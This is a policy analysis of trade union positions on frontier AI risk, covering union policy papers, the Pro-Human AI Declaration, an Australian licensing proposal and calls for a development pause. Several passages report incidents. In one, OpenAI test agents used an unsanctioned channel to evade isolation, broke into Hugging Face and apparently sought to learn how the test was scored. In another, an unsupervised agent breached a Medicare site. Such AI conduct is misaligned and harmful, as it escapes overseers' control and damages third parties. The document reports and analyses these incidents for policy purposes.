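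Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027. IHRB welcomed the choice because it could bring human rights and labour specialists into the discussions. The ILO and IndustriALL both have their headquarters in the city. No union role at the summit was publicly known by early December 2026. If the Swiss government settles the declaration as early as India did, unions will need to reach the national negotiators well before the summit opens.

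## What international union policies say and leave out about frontier AI

International union policy papers hardly mention severe misuse or loss of control of AI. Unions also said little about frontier safety at the AI summits, but a speaker with a few minutes on a panel has to leave most things out. The papers are a better guide to what unions want, because unions choose the subjects themselves and have room to cover them.

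### What the texts cover

The ETUC's executive committee adopted a resolution, *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit* (2025), in March 2025. IndustriALL followed in October with a policy paper, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The ITF launched its principles in Colombo on 16 September 2026, on behalf of unions representing more than 16.6 million transport workers, according to the ITF's *Transport unions adopt global principles*.

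The ITUC set out its demands at the Paris summit in February 2025, and Scoop reproduced them. UNI published its *10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* in 2017, long before governments began to discuss frontier AI, so its statements around the Paris summit are a better guide to its current position.

The table covers the whole ETUC resolution, four chapters of IndustriALL's paper (on management, jobs, safety and wealth), the ITF's presentation of its principles at their launch, and the ITUC and UNI statements from Paris. "No" means only that the risk does not appear in the material covered.

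| | ETUC | IndustriALL | ITF | ITUC | UNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, by backing the employers' pledge |
| Job loss | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Concentrated power | Yes | Yes | Partly, in criticism of "tech giants" | No, but its company list covers this | No |
| Harm in the value chain | Yes | No | No | Partly, for platform workers | Yes |
| Severe misuse (cyber or biological) | No | No | No | No | No |
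| Loss of control | No | No | No, but notes calls to slow AI development | No | No |
| Main remedies | EU directive on algorithms at work; liability law; action against monopolies | Binding law; joint audits; retraining; fairer taxes | Assessment and negotiation before deployment; human authority in safety-critical work | Union involvement; human oversight; ILO convention on platform work | Collective bargaining and regulation |

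The ETUC addresses the most issues. It wants governments to address AI's energy and water use, payment for creative work that developers use as training data, and Europe's dependence on American and Chinese companies. IndustriALL comes close to addressing severe misuse when it calls for a crackdown on cybercrime, but it asks for this only to protect workers' personal data.

### How to classify a passage about control

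The ETUC wants an EU directive on algorithmic systems at work to guarantee that people oversee every decision AI makes, which it calls the "human-in-control principle". It also demands that workers can challenge and overturn decisions affecting their employment or well-being. The word "control" makes these texts easy to misread, because out of context it could refer to preventing a frontier model from evading its developer.

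One way to classify such a passage is to ask whether its demand would still make sense if the software did exactly what its owner wanted. This demand would, because an employer can fully control a program that dismisses people unfairly, so the passage counts as being about workplace harm.

IndustriALL's demand for emergency stops is less clear-cut, because a robot that hits a worker is not doing what its owner wants. However, IndustriALL is concerned with collisions and malfunctions, and it assumes that the stop button will work, whereas loss of control begins when a system can't be stopped.

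ITF guidance on new technology is also easy to misread. It warns that employers "can unintentionally lose effective control over important aspects of their business". The ITF is describing companies that introduce technology badly. For example, a haulier's managers could lose control in this sense because they no longer understand how their own software plans routes, even if the software does not resist them.

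The word "existential" in a union text does not necessarily refer to human extinction. In *Human intelligence must dictate AI work*, an article on the Irish Congress of Trade Unions' website, Dooley calls generative AI "an existential threat to the future of journalism and to society", but the article is about machines replacing human thought and work.

### Silence and apparent rejection

An organisation that leaves a risk out of a policy paper has not necessarily rejected it. In 2023 the ITUC, ETUC, UNI and IndustriALL signed the Bletchley letter, which called existential risks remote, but they do not repeat that judgement in the passages compared here. The organisations may have changed their minds or seen no need to say it again.

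Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, has acknowledged catastrophic risk from AI but has not campaigned on it. In *New United Nations report reveals need for stronger international oversight* (2026), it covered a preliminary report by 40 experts on a UN scientific panel. It quoted, without disputing it, the panel's warning that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", either by itself or through misuse.

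Education International and the ITUC complained that the UN discussion had neglected AI's effects on work and the role of collective bargaining. They wanted these subjects added and did not ask the UN to drop any others. Education International also asked for proper vetting of classroom AI and for unions to take part in future discussions, but it made no demand of its own about catastrophic harm. The next discussion is due in New York in May 2027.

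In October 2026, the Irish Congress planned to argue that "catastrophising" over the risk of job losses would undermine attempts to improve job quality, according to The Irish Times' *Union boss set to warn politicians on hazard of mishandling artificial intelligence* (2026). This warning was about employment, so it does not show whether the Congress accepts or rejects concerns about human extinction, AI-assisted attacks or loss of control.

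In 2023 the Congress's social policy officer, Laura Bambrick, told an Irish parliamentary committee that "we need to prepare for technological unemployment", according to The Irish Times' *Policies required to provide for those who lose their jobs* (2023). She wanted a just transition for people who lost their jobs. In her opening statement (2023), she also said that AI offered "immense opportunities" to improve work.

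The two positions are compatible. A government convinced that jobs will disappear whatever it does might prepare unemployment benefits and neglect the quality of the jobs that remain. Irish unions had recent reason to worry about being left out of such decisions. A week before the Congress's warning, Kevin Callinan, general secretary of the Irish union Fórsa, complained that none of the 30 organisations that contributed to the health service's AI strategy represented workers. He was not "in outright opposition" to AI, according to The Irish Times' *Workers as well as employers need to feel AI benefit* (2026).

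### Why unions might leave frontier risk out

None of the five bodies in the table is known to have explained the omission, so every explanation involves some guesswork.

The simplest explanation is that unions have a mandate to deal with work. The ITUC's mission is to promote and defend workers' rights and interests, according to JPIC, a website on justice, peace and the environment. The ITF limits its principles to AI that affects transport workers. But the ETUC also writes about data centres' water use and proposes a publicly funded social media platform, and Labour 20 called for a universal ban on nuclear weapons in 2025. A limited mandate explains why unions put work first, but not why they would leave out AI-assisted biological attacks altogether.

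The remedies available to unions may better explain what their policies leave out. When the ITF launched its principles, it noted that "even industry leaders" were calling for regulation and slower development, and that the debate about AI was converging on transparency, independent scrutiny and human control. Frank Moreels, its incoming president, said the principles "turn those demands into enforceable workplace rights". The ITF therefore knew about the warnings and chose to address the part it could negotiate over.

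Unions plausibly choose policy subjects partly according to what bargaining can achieve. A rail union, for example, can bargain with a train operator over who may override signalling software, but not over how an AI developer tests its next model for biological risks. Unions also have a great deal left to negotiate with employers, since IndustriALL says most of them have no collective agreement that specifically covers AI. But unions regularly lobby governments for things no employer could grant, such as higher taxes on capital gains, and there is no direct evidence that a focus on bargaining kept frontier risk out of their policies.

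Unions distrust technology companies. *Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses* (Breese, 2026) describes internal documents suggesting that Amazon collects "hundreds of data points" for this monitoring. Moreels complained that companies selling AI to transport firms say "nothing about what happens when they fail". A union might well discount a company's warning about extinction if it considered the company hostile or dishonest.

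Whether distrust caused the silence is much less certain. The ITF treated industry leaders' warnings as support for its own demands rather than dismissing them as publicity. Distrust is also a good reason to want outside inspection of frontier models, because a company that misleads workers about scheduling software might mislead the public about a dangerous test result.

There is less evidence that unions lack the technical staff. TUAC's staff is small, but that is weak evidence about the expertise available to other unions. A union short of specialists would find it hard to write standards for testing whether a model could help design a pathogen, but it could still ask governments to set them. Education International passed on the UN panel's warning without doing any of the science.

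Members may also disagree. Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, reports that some American union leaders who embrace AI have met resistance from ordinary members. An international federation has even more opinions to reconcile. But this dispute is about how far unions should accept AI, which their policy papers cover in detail, so disagreement alone evidently does not keep a subject out of them. It is also unclear whether many affiliates have debated catastrophic risk at all.

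The bargaining explanation fits the ITF best, since Moreels came close to giving it himself. It is unclear which of these explanations apply to the other bodies, and several may be true.

### OpenAI on the ITUC's company list

In autumn 2026 the ITUC added OpenAI to its list of companies that undermine democracy, along with the investment firm Apollo and the French group Bolloré, which has large media interests. LabourStart's union news page *Artificial Intelligence, Workers and Unions* listed the announcement on 2 November.

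The ITUC's reasons were probably about power and politics rather than safety, since its description of the listed companies doesn't mention dangerous AI models. In 2024 it said the companies profit from violating union and human rights, monopolising media and technology, worsening climate change and privatising public services, according to Scoop's *Corporate Underminers Of Democracy*. It also accused them of lobbying to block policies that could hold them accountable, and their wealthy leaders of financing far-right politicians.

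The ITUC's 2024 list consisted of Amazon, Blackstone, ExxonMobil, Glencore, Meta, Tesla and Vanguard. According to Common Dreams, the ITUC chose them using existing research and talks with allied groups, and planned to add other "market-leading" companies. A later list included the defence and technology companies Palantir, Anduril and SpaceX. JPIC describes the later list's themes as technological control and the militarisation of the economy.

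Todd Brogan, the ITUC's director of campaigns and organising, said in 2024 that the companies were "shifting power away from democracy at every level", according to il manifesto global. A safety complaint is unlikely to explain why the ITUC added all three together, because neither Bolloré nor Apollo develops frontier AI.

This is an inference from the list's purpose and membership, and the ITUC may also have had safety objections to OpenAI. The company's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July, which would have given the ITUC grounds for such objections. The two concerns also overlap in lobbying, because a company with enough influence to weaken a law on workplace surveillance may also be able to weaken one on testing frontier models.

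### Which demands would also reduce catastrophic risk

Most union demands apply mainly to employers that use AI. If these measures also covered the companies that develop frontier models, unions could help to prevent a catastrophe even without mentioning that risk. The table shows how five kinds of measure would have to change to cover both groups.

| Measure | What these unions ask for | What it would need to reduce catastrophic risk |
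|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | No specific demand; IndustriALL supports the right to refuse unsafe work | Protection for AI company staff who report dangers to the public |
| Audits | IndustriALL wants regular joint audits of workplace AI, particularly for bias | Independent tests of frontier models for dangerous abilities, before release |
| Incident reporting | No specific demand; the ITF says workers are the first to notice failures | A duty to report serious incidents to an authority that can warn others |
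| Liability | The ETUC wants the EU to reconsider withdrawing its AI Liability Directive | Clear liability for developers as well as employers |
| Human power to stop a system | The ETUC wants workers to be able to overturn decisions; IndustriALL wants emergency stops | A shutdown method that works even if a model tries to evade it |

The right to refuse unsafe work illustrates the gap. It normally protects people from danger in their own jobs, such as a machine without a guard. An engineer who thinks a new model could help terrorists may face no such danger, and so needs a protected reporting channel of the kind that governments promised in the Paris Call.

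Liability could do more, because a company that may have to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive. The ETUC objected, mainly because of concerns about workplace accidents, unfair dismissals and biased hiring. It also worried that workers who operate AI could be held liable instead of the companies that develop it or decide to use it.

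Liability, however, is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters. If a developer worth €500 billion released a model that caused €5 trillion of damage, a court could take everything the company owned and still recover only a tenth of the cost. The developer therefore has too little reason to be careful. After a catastrophe that killed most people, there might be no court to hear the case. Governments would also need safety rules that apply before a model is released.

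Human authority over essential services could limit the damage from severe misuse of AI, though the ITF asks for it for other reasons. If attackers used AI to disable a railway's control software, staff with the authority and training to stop trains and run a basic service by hand could prevent deaths. They would need regular practice, which an employer might cut once the software seemed reliable. In *Digital Transition*, the Workers' Group of the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) asks for meaningful human control over all uses of AI. Control over a railway, however, would not let its staff shut down a model running in someone else's data centre.

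A few union demands do apply to AI developers. The ETUC and the AFL-CIO both want workers to have a say in research and development, which the AFL-CIO called for in principles it published in October 2025. If those workers included employees of frontier AI companies, they could negotiate over the time allowed for safety tests or the right to object to a release. An older ITF paper proposed certification for programmers and a law making people ultimately responsible for AI's impacts. Certification could cover the handling of dangerous models, although the ITF had human-centred design in mind.

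Other demands, such as retraining, profit-sharing, fairer taxes and limits on surveillance, could make AI much better for workers but would do almost nothing about catastrophic risk. For example, they would not change whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

The ETUC wants the EU to encourage open-source and decentralised AI models to weaken the largest technology companies, but this could increase the danger from frontier AI. Publishing a model lets smaller firms and public bodies use it without depending on its developer. However, the developer cannot recall the copies, and users may be able to remove the safeguards. The ETUC could keep most of the benefit by supporting open models only after independent tests have found that they would not seriously help attackers.

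## Unions that have taken up warnings of catastrophic risk

Some national unions began to campaign on frontier risk in 2026, although the international federations hardly mention it in their policies. In the United States, teachers' and actors' unions backed a declaration against superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. In Australia, the head of the national union centre asked the government to license AI models. By December, the president of the American teachers' union wanted an immediate pause in developing the most dangerous models.

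### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked on extreme risks from technology since 2014, announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on 4 March. According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), a coalition wrote the declaration in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Its supporters include the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the former presidential candidate Ralph Nader, several Christian groups and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio.

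One of the declaration's 33 short principles would ban companies from developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that they can do so safely and keep it under control, and until the idea has "strong public buy-in". Because the ban would cover development, a company could not train such a system even if it promised to keep it off the market. The principle does not specify who decides when these conditions are met. A government would have to settle what counts as scientific consensus and how much public support is enough before it could write a law.

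Several other principles concern loss of control or catastrophe:

- Powerful AI systems must have an off switch that lets operators shut them down promptly.
- Developers must not design systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.
- Highly autonomous systems need independent review before development begins, unless people can obviously control them.
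- Executives responsible for catastrophic harm should face criminal penalties.

These demands apply to the companies that build AI, whereas most union demands apply to employers that use it. The declaration has much less on work. Its supporters want AI's benefits to be widely shared and decisions about AI's role in transforming work to have democratic support. None of the 33 principles mentions collective bargaining.

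### What the unions signed

Hardin names three labour organisations among the supporters: the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors and broadcasters. The AFT has 1.875 million members, according to an AFT press release (2026).

Hardin does not name the AFL-CIO among the supporters, although that list is incomplete. Liz Shuler created the institute in 2021, according to the AFL-CIO, but the institute and the federation sometimes sign documents separately. The institute's signature therefore does not show that the AFL-CIO's member unions agreed to prohibit superintelligence.

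The institute also qualified its support in a supplementary statement published with the declaration. It supported "the spirit" of the principles and affirmed their five general themes, such as keeping humans in charge, but did not mention superintelligence. Most of the statement is about work, and in it the institute asks governments for measures including stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a role for workers in AI research.

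The institute wanted people to recognise AI's limitations and not to accept that its adoption is inevitable. This emphasis differs from a warning about superintelligence, but the two are compatible, because someone could believe both that today's AI cannot replace a nurse's hands-on work and that a much stronger successor might be dangerous.

Even signatories who added no qualification did not necessarily endorse every clause, since the Future of Life Institute says that all signatories "agree with the spirit of the following principles". An actors' union, for example, would have good reason to sign for the labelling of AI-generated content alone. The AFT's later statements make its president's view much clearer.

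In 2023 the AFL-CIO signed the Bletchley letter, which called existential risks remote. Less than three years later, its institute supported a declaration alongside some of the people who take those risks most seriously. This shows a willingness to cooperate, but not that the federation now thinks a catastrophe is likely.

FLI supported a labour campaign in return. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reproduces a letter to Congress led by the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and three other groups. The AFL-CIO, its institute and the AFT signed it. FLI added its name in an update dated 7 May, after the letter had gone to Congress.

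The letter is about how employers' use of AI can harm workers' rights, privacy and livelihoods. It asks for federal protections that states can exceed, and makes no demand about superintelligence or loss of control. FLI was therefore supporting labour's agenda even though the letter left out its own main concern. But FLI was also campaigning for state AI safety rules, so it had its own reason to oppose a federal law that would block them.

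### Donnelly's argument

Melissa Donnelly took up the subject of catastrophic AI risk in September 2026, just after becoming secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU). Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had recently warned that AI could end humanity. Fortune (2026) suggested that his warning spread further than earlier ones partly because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk then all said that AI was advancing too quickly.

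Donnelly (2026), in *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control*, found it tempting to dismiss executives who give these warnings, because they stand to gain a lot of money if people believe their technology is powerful. Many trade unionists would give the same reason for ignoring them. But Donnelly thought that the resignations of worried researchers "shouldn't be ignored". The distinction is sensible because a researcher who gives up a well-paid job has less to gain from a false alarm than a chief executive does, though a sincere researcher can still be wrong.

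Donnelly wrote that "you don't need to believe the most cataclysmic future scenarios" to see that the most advanced models already pose serious risks, including child sexual abuse material, disinformation and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. She welcomed Anthropic's work against malicious uses such as bioweapons, but did not want to leave this kind of regulation to private companies. She concluded that governments should license AI models.

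This reasoning could lead a reader to support safety audits whether they put the probability of extinction at one in ten or one in a million. But some of the present risks on Donnelly's list support a licence better than others. People can make abuse images with small models run on their own computers, so licensing the largest developers would do little to stop this. Cyberattacks are a stronger reason for a licence, because a more capable model can give an attacker more help.

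Donnelly also relied on catastrophic scenarios in places. She wanted a regulator strong enough to deal with "the existential threat" that AI's builders describe, and ended by warning that advanced AI could move beyond anyone's control. A sceptic could support her proposed licence because of present risks and still reject these scenarios as speculative.

The table compares her argument with the premises of the Bletchley letter.

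| The 2023 letter | Donnelly in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI already harms workers and other people | Agrees, and adds cyberattacks and abuse images |
| Catastrophic risks are speculative | Leaves their likelihood open, but considers resignations and incidents reasons to act |
| Attention to them crowds out present harms | Does not claim this, and proposes one licence for both |
| People whom AI affects should have a say | Agrees, and argues that workers need protection outside work as well |

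The biggest difference is over the second premise, and much of it arose because the letter's signatories had no incident like the Hugging Face break-in to consider in October 2023. Donnelly also avoided the weakest part of the signatories' case, since one licence can require a company to guard against both disinformation and bioweapons.

### The incidents behind the argument

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they communicated through an unsanctioned channel. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had used the channel and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

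Donnelly asked how hundreds of agents could have operated undetected for days. Whatever the motive, a leading developer had failed to notice what its own systems were doing, which is a good reason for outsiders to check its precautions. The break-in is weaker evidence for the extinction warnings, because it doesn't show that agents would try to harm people or that OpenAI could not have stopped them once it noticed.

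In a second incident, an unsupervised OpenAI agent breached a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The breach did not compromise personal data, but OpenAI was slow to disclose it, according to The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026).

In November Donnelly told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach showed how dangerous the technology could be and how irresponsible its developers were. *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry* (Sugue, 2026) quotes her complaint that OpenAI "could not even be bothered to send an email to the right address". She also complained that National Australia Bank had refused to tell the union whether AI was involved in 2,500 job cuts.

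### How the licence would work

Donnelly's proposal covers developers and deployers of AI in Australia. To keep a licence, a company would have to:

- be open about the AI products it sells in the country, with regular safety audits;
- develop safeguards against high-risk uses;
- have effective governance;
- report major incidents.

The country's new AI Safety Institute would run the scheme, with greater powers than it has now. The ACTU had already welcomed the institute in *Unions welcome new AI Safety Institute* as a way to test models that companies often develop overseas. A company that broke the rules would face "stiff penalties", and the government could ultimately ban its models from the Australian market if they caused harm by operating unsafely. Donnelly did not say how large the fines would be or which models would be powerful enough to need a licence.

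The duty to report incidents would have applied most clearly to the Medicare breach. The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case because it happened during a test and did not involve a product on sale in Australia. An auditor who examined only products might never have looked at how OpenAI isolated its test agents. The regulator could address this by making test security part of "effective governance".

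Even under a well-drafted national licence, Australia could ban a company from selling a dangerous model there but could not stop it from training the model in California. If somebody used that model to make a pathogen, the disease could still reach Australia. Donnelly partly addressed this by asking Australia to act first and then work with other democracies.

### Objections to licensing

One objection is that AI companies could leave. Olivia Shen, an expert on AI and national security, told the AAP news agency that AI companies can abandon a small market like Australia's more easily than a large one. Harsh penalties might also discourage investment that the government hopes will raise productivity, but light ones might achieve nothing. Shen pointed to Australia's planned law on social media harms, with fines of up to A$109.2 million, as a possible model.

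Suppose an AI developer has annual revenue of A$50 billion, of which A$1 billion comes from Australia. The maximum fine under the social media law would be about 0.2% of its revenue, which it could treat as a business expense. A fine of 4% of global revenue, the maximum the EU can impose for severe breaches of data protection rules, would be A$2 billion. This equals two years of Australian sales, so the developer might prefer to leave Australia. Its customers there would then lose access to the model, whether or not the model was dangerous.

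Licensing can also protect established companies from competition. An audit costing A$2 million would hardly affect OpenAI but might ruin a company with 20 employees. The government could exempt small developers unless their models had dangerous abilities, but it would then have to define those abilities and test for them. The Queenslander notes that much will depend on which firms count as "frontier".

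These objections are better arguments for setting a high threshold and coordinating penalties with larger markets than for having no licence. None of them shows that the companies should regulate themselves.

### What the ACTU has obtained

The ACTU had previously concentrated on employers. It wanted them to reach enforceable agreements with employees before introducing AI, backed by a national AI law and a new authority, according to iTnews' *Union calls for 'mandatory' employee consultations on AI programs*. Donnelly's licence added duties for developers to these demands.

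The ACTU would permit more frontier AI development in Australia, on conditions, and is not calling for a stop to building AI. Its *Joint Statement on Sovereign AI Capability in Australia* proposes Australian-controlled infrastructure and locally developed models, which would also provide secure, well-paid jobs. Donnelly wanted rules in place before major American developers could train models in the country.

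On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory AI rules and a regulator, with possible criminal charges for frontier companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct. The ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* points out that unions had been asking for such protections since 2024, but its summary of the announcement does not mention a licence. Parliament had yet to pass the legislation.

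The unions made their demand early enough to have influenced the government, and Albanese's Labor government has reason to listen to them. But AAP reported that the Medicare breach had triggered the reforms, and a government embarrassed by a foreign company's agent might have acted without union pressure. The ACTU probably helped make the idea of a regulator acceptable, and the breach may explain the timing of the reforms.

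The announcement is also in tension with the Carolina Principles, a non-binding text in which G20 innovation ministers had called on governments two months earlier to avoid creating new bodies to govern AI. Australia belongs to the G20, but its government still planned a regulator.

In neighbouring New Zealand, the national union centre, the NZCTU, kept to a narrower agenda. *Workers must be at the centre of all AI policy* (2026), published a week before Donnelly's article, demanded retraining, a just transition and rules to protect workers' fundamental rights. The NZCTU also accused the government of copying "Silicon Valley hype". In context, the complaint was about enthusiasm for AI at work, so it doesn't show that the NZCTU rejects warnings of extinction.

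### What unions mean by "existential"

American unions often call AI an existential threat, but they usually mean that it threatens jobs and conditions, not that it could kill everyone. The AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI* describes a press conference in Sacramento on the "existential risks that AI poses to workers". It lists lost or worse jobs, reduced safety and privacy, and violations of civil and labour rights. In October 2026 Shuler called AI the greatest threat to jobs in a very long time, according to Arbetsvärlden's *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026).

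The word could also refer to the survival of unions. A union depends on its members' dues and their ability to stop work. If a trucking company can run its lorries without drivers, a drivers' strike costs it little. The Sacramento release comes close to this meaning when it mentions labour rights, but does not say that unions could disappear.

When the AFL-CIO launched its AI principles in October 2025, Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's union federation, said, "Unregulated AI poses an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity." The rest of the statement was about technology companies that resist regulation and build systems that harm workers. The AFL-CIO's announcement did not mention loss of control or biological weapons. The remark shows that a senior figure in the federation was willing to describe AI as a threat to humanity, but not that the federation had a policy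 on that threat.

Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, uses "existential" in two senses in *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (2026). The article first warns of AI systems that pose "potentially catastrophic or existential risks". It later describes an "existential threat" to AFT members' retirement savings and the American economy, because so much investment in AI depends on debt. A stock market crash could ruin a teacher's pension even if no AI system did anything dangerous.

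### Gradual loss of control

In July 2026, Canada's National Union of Public and General Employees (NUPGE) raised the possibility that people could also lose control of AI slowly. It did so at a reception in Charlottetown on the eve of a meeting of provincial premiers. The premiers of British Columbia and New Brunswick attended the reception.

One speaker was David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the Université de Montréal. According to NUPGE (2026), Krueger fears that companies and governments could hand over economic, political and cultural power to AI until people can no longer direct the future. If AI's goals then differed from human interests, people might lose the ability to secure basic necessities. Krueger proposed a global moratorium on frontier AI development.

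NUPGE's president, Bert Blundon, accepted part of the diagnosis but not the moratorium. He described the danger as "a slow, compounding process of ceding control" that becomes harder to reverse. He proposed impact assessments, consultation, and clear information about which powers officials have delegated to AI and how they can take them back.

Suppose a province uses AI to recommend who gets disability benefits. In the first year, staff check every recommendation. Later they check one in ten, and the province stops filling vacant posts because the system seems accurate. After five years, few employees know how to assess a claim themselves. The province could still switch the system off, but thousands of people would then wait months for their money, so ministers would be reluctant to do it.

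This is a practical loss of control, even though the software never resists anyone. It would be a catastrophe in Krueger's sense only if something similar happened across most of society and people could not reverse it. But NUPGE's remedies would help at the early stage, and unions are well placed to notice when an employer no longer has enough trained staff to work without a system. The remedies would help less against a frontier model that acted dangerously before any government relied on it.

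### Responses to the calls for a slowdown

Weingarten has given the clearest known union response to calls for a slowdown. In September, VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'* quoted her as saying that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity "are no longer the stuff of science fiction". The summary of the original column, the AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), asks officials to make safety as important as innovation.

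On 1 December Weingarten went much further, calling for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, until there are enforceable safeguards that independent experts have verified. She also wanted to prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system modifies itself to become more capable and may then make further improvements faster.

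The immediate pause was new for the AFT, but the Pro-Human Declaration had already opposed systems that improve themselves autonomously. The declaration's ban applies to superintelligence, whereas Weingarten's pause would also cover less capable systems if they were dangerous enough. She did not say who would decide which systems are that dangerous. A developer could claim that its next model posed no catastrophic risk and carry on, unless a regulator had the power to test the model and disagree.

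It is also unclear how far Weingarten's call for a pause represents AFT members. She wrote it in the first person ("I am calling"). The AFT's *Resolutions adopted at Convention 2026* (2026) includes "Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence", which delegates had passed at that year's convention. The resolution's title also refers to democracy, workers, students and the planet, but not to a pause.

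The AFT continues to work with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. Weingarten argued that this is compatible with a pause, because helping a teacher with existing AI is very different from building autonomous systems that may escape oversight. The partnership could make the union reluctant to criticise the companies, but Weingarten still asked two of them to stop some of their most important work.

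The AFL-CIO's position is less clear. In April 2026, months before the executives asked for a slowdown, Shuler called the race to advance AI without protections for people "reckless and dangerous", according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*. The federation's June convention passed a resolution in favour of "responsible and careful technological change". The North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention* describes the convention as setting policy for the next five years, so the federation had settled its programme before the autumn debate began.

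*Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that by October the AFL-CIO was asking states to restrict workplace surveillance and healthcare decisions made without human oversight. These measures do not slow the development of frontier models.

In early December it was still unclear whether the AFL-CIO, TUC, ITUC or TUAC had taken a position on a slowdown. The ITF had mentioned the calls for a slowdown when it launched its principles in September, but used them to support its own demands on transport. A union can support part of a slowdown without using the word. For example, Donnelly's audits might delay a model's release in Australia.

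### The split over data centres

American unions would find it hard to agree on anything that slows AI's growth, as the dispute over data centres shows. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a moratorium on new data centres while policymakers assess their effects. This could slow frontier AI, because developers need large amounts of computing power to train and run models, but it would also take work away from electricians, plumbers and carpenters.

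*Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) gives figures that explain the construction unions' opposition. Private spending on non-residential construction, excluding data centres, was nearly 8% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, while spending on data centres reached a record $6.5 billion in July. A group of 14 construction unions formed a training partnership with OpenAI in March and announced a labour agreement in April for a large data centre campus in Michigan.

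Some construction unions have since joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in an alliance to fight moratoriums, according to Bomey. That autumn, the ITUC added OpenAI to its list of companies that undermine democracy. Both decisions make sense, since an electrician may get several years of work from OpenAI, while the ITUC has to consider how the company uses its wealth and political influence around the world.

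At the AFL-CIO convention, state leaders such as Chrissy Lynch of Massachusetts opposed the moratorium and argued that companies could build data centres responsibly, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*. The Office and Professional Employees International Union took the other side, with its president, Tyler Turner, arguing that labour should unite against data centre construction because of the technology it makes possible. The union's clerical members have more to fear from AI than from a fall in construction, so this disagreement also closely follows members' interests.

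Even Weingarten said in the summer that the AFT did not support a national data centre moratorium, although she had appeared at an event where Sanders unveiled a bill for one. A union can consistently oppose this moratorium and want a pause on dangerous models, since hospitals and schools also use data centres for ordinary computing. But the pause would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can see a building site from the road, whereas a company might train a prohibited model in an existing data centre.

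This makes agreement more likely on conditions for frontier models than on limits to construction. An electrician could support safety tests for the models that will run in a new data centre without losing the job of wiring it. But the same conflict would return if the tests were strict enough to reduce demand for data centres.

### No route yet into international labour texts

No OECD or G20 labour text is known to call for a licence for AI models, a ban on superintelligence or a pause in frontier development. This is partly because Labour 20 issued its statement to the G20 in March 2026 and TUAC sent its statement to OECD ministers in May, months before Donnelly and Weingarten made their proposals. The G20 also had no employment working group at the time in which a government could have put forward the ACTU's licence.

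The AFL-CIO institute had already backed the Pro-Human Declaration when TUAC issued its May statement, but TUAC's main demands on AI were still about work. Shuler also leads TUAC, but that does not authorize her to present the institute's qualified signature as the agreed view of TUAC's affiliates.

The ACTU belongs to TUAC and could propose its licence at one of TUAC's twice-yearly plenaries. The proposal would need support from other affiliates, including the AFL-CIO, whose construction unions have contracts that depend on AI companies continuing to expand.
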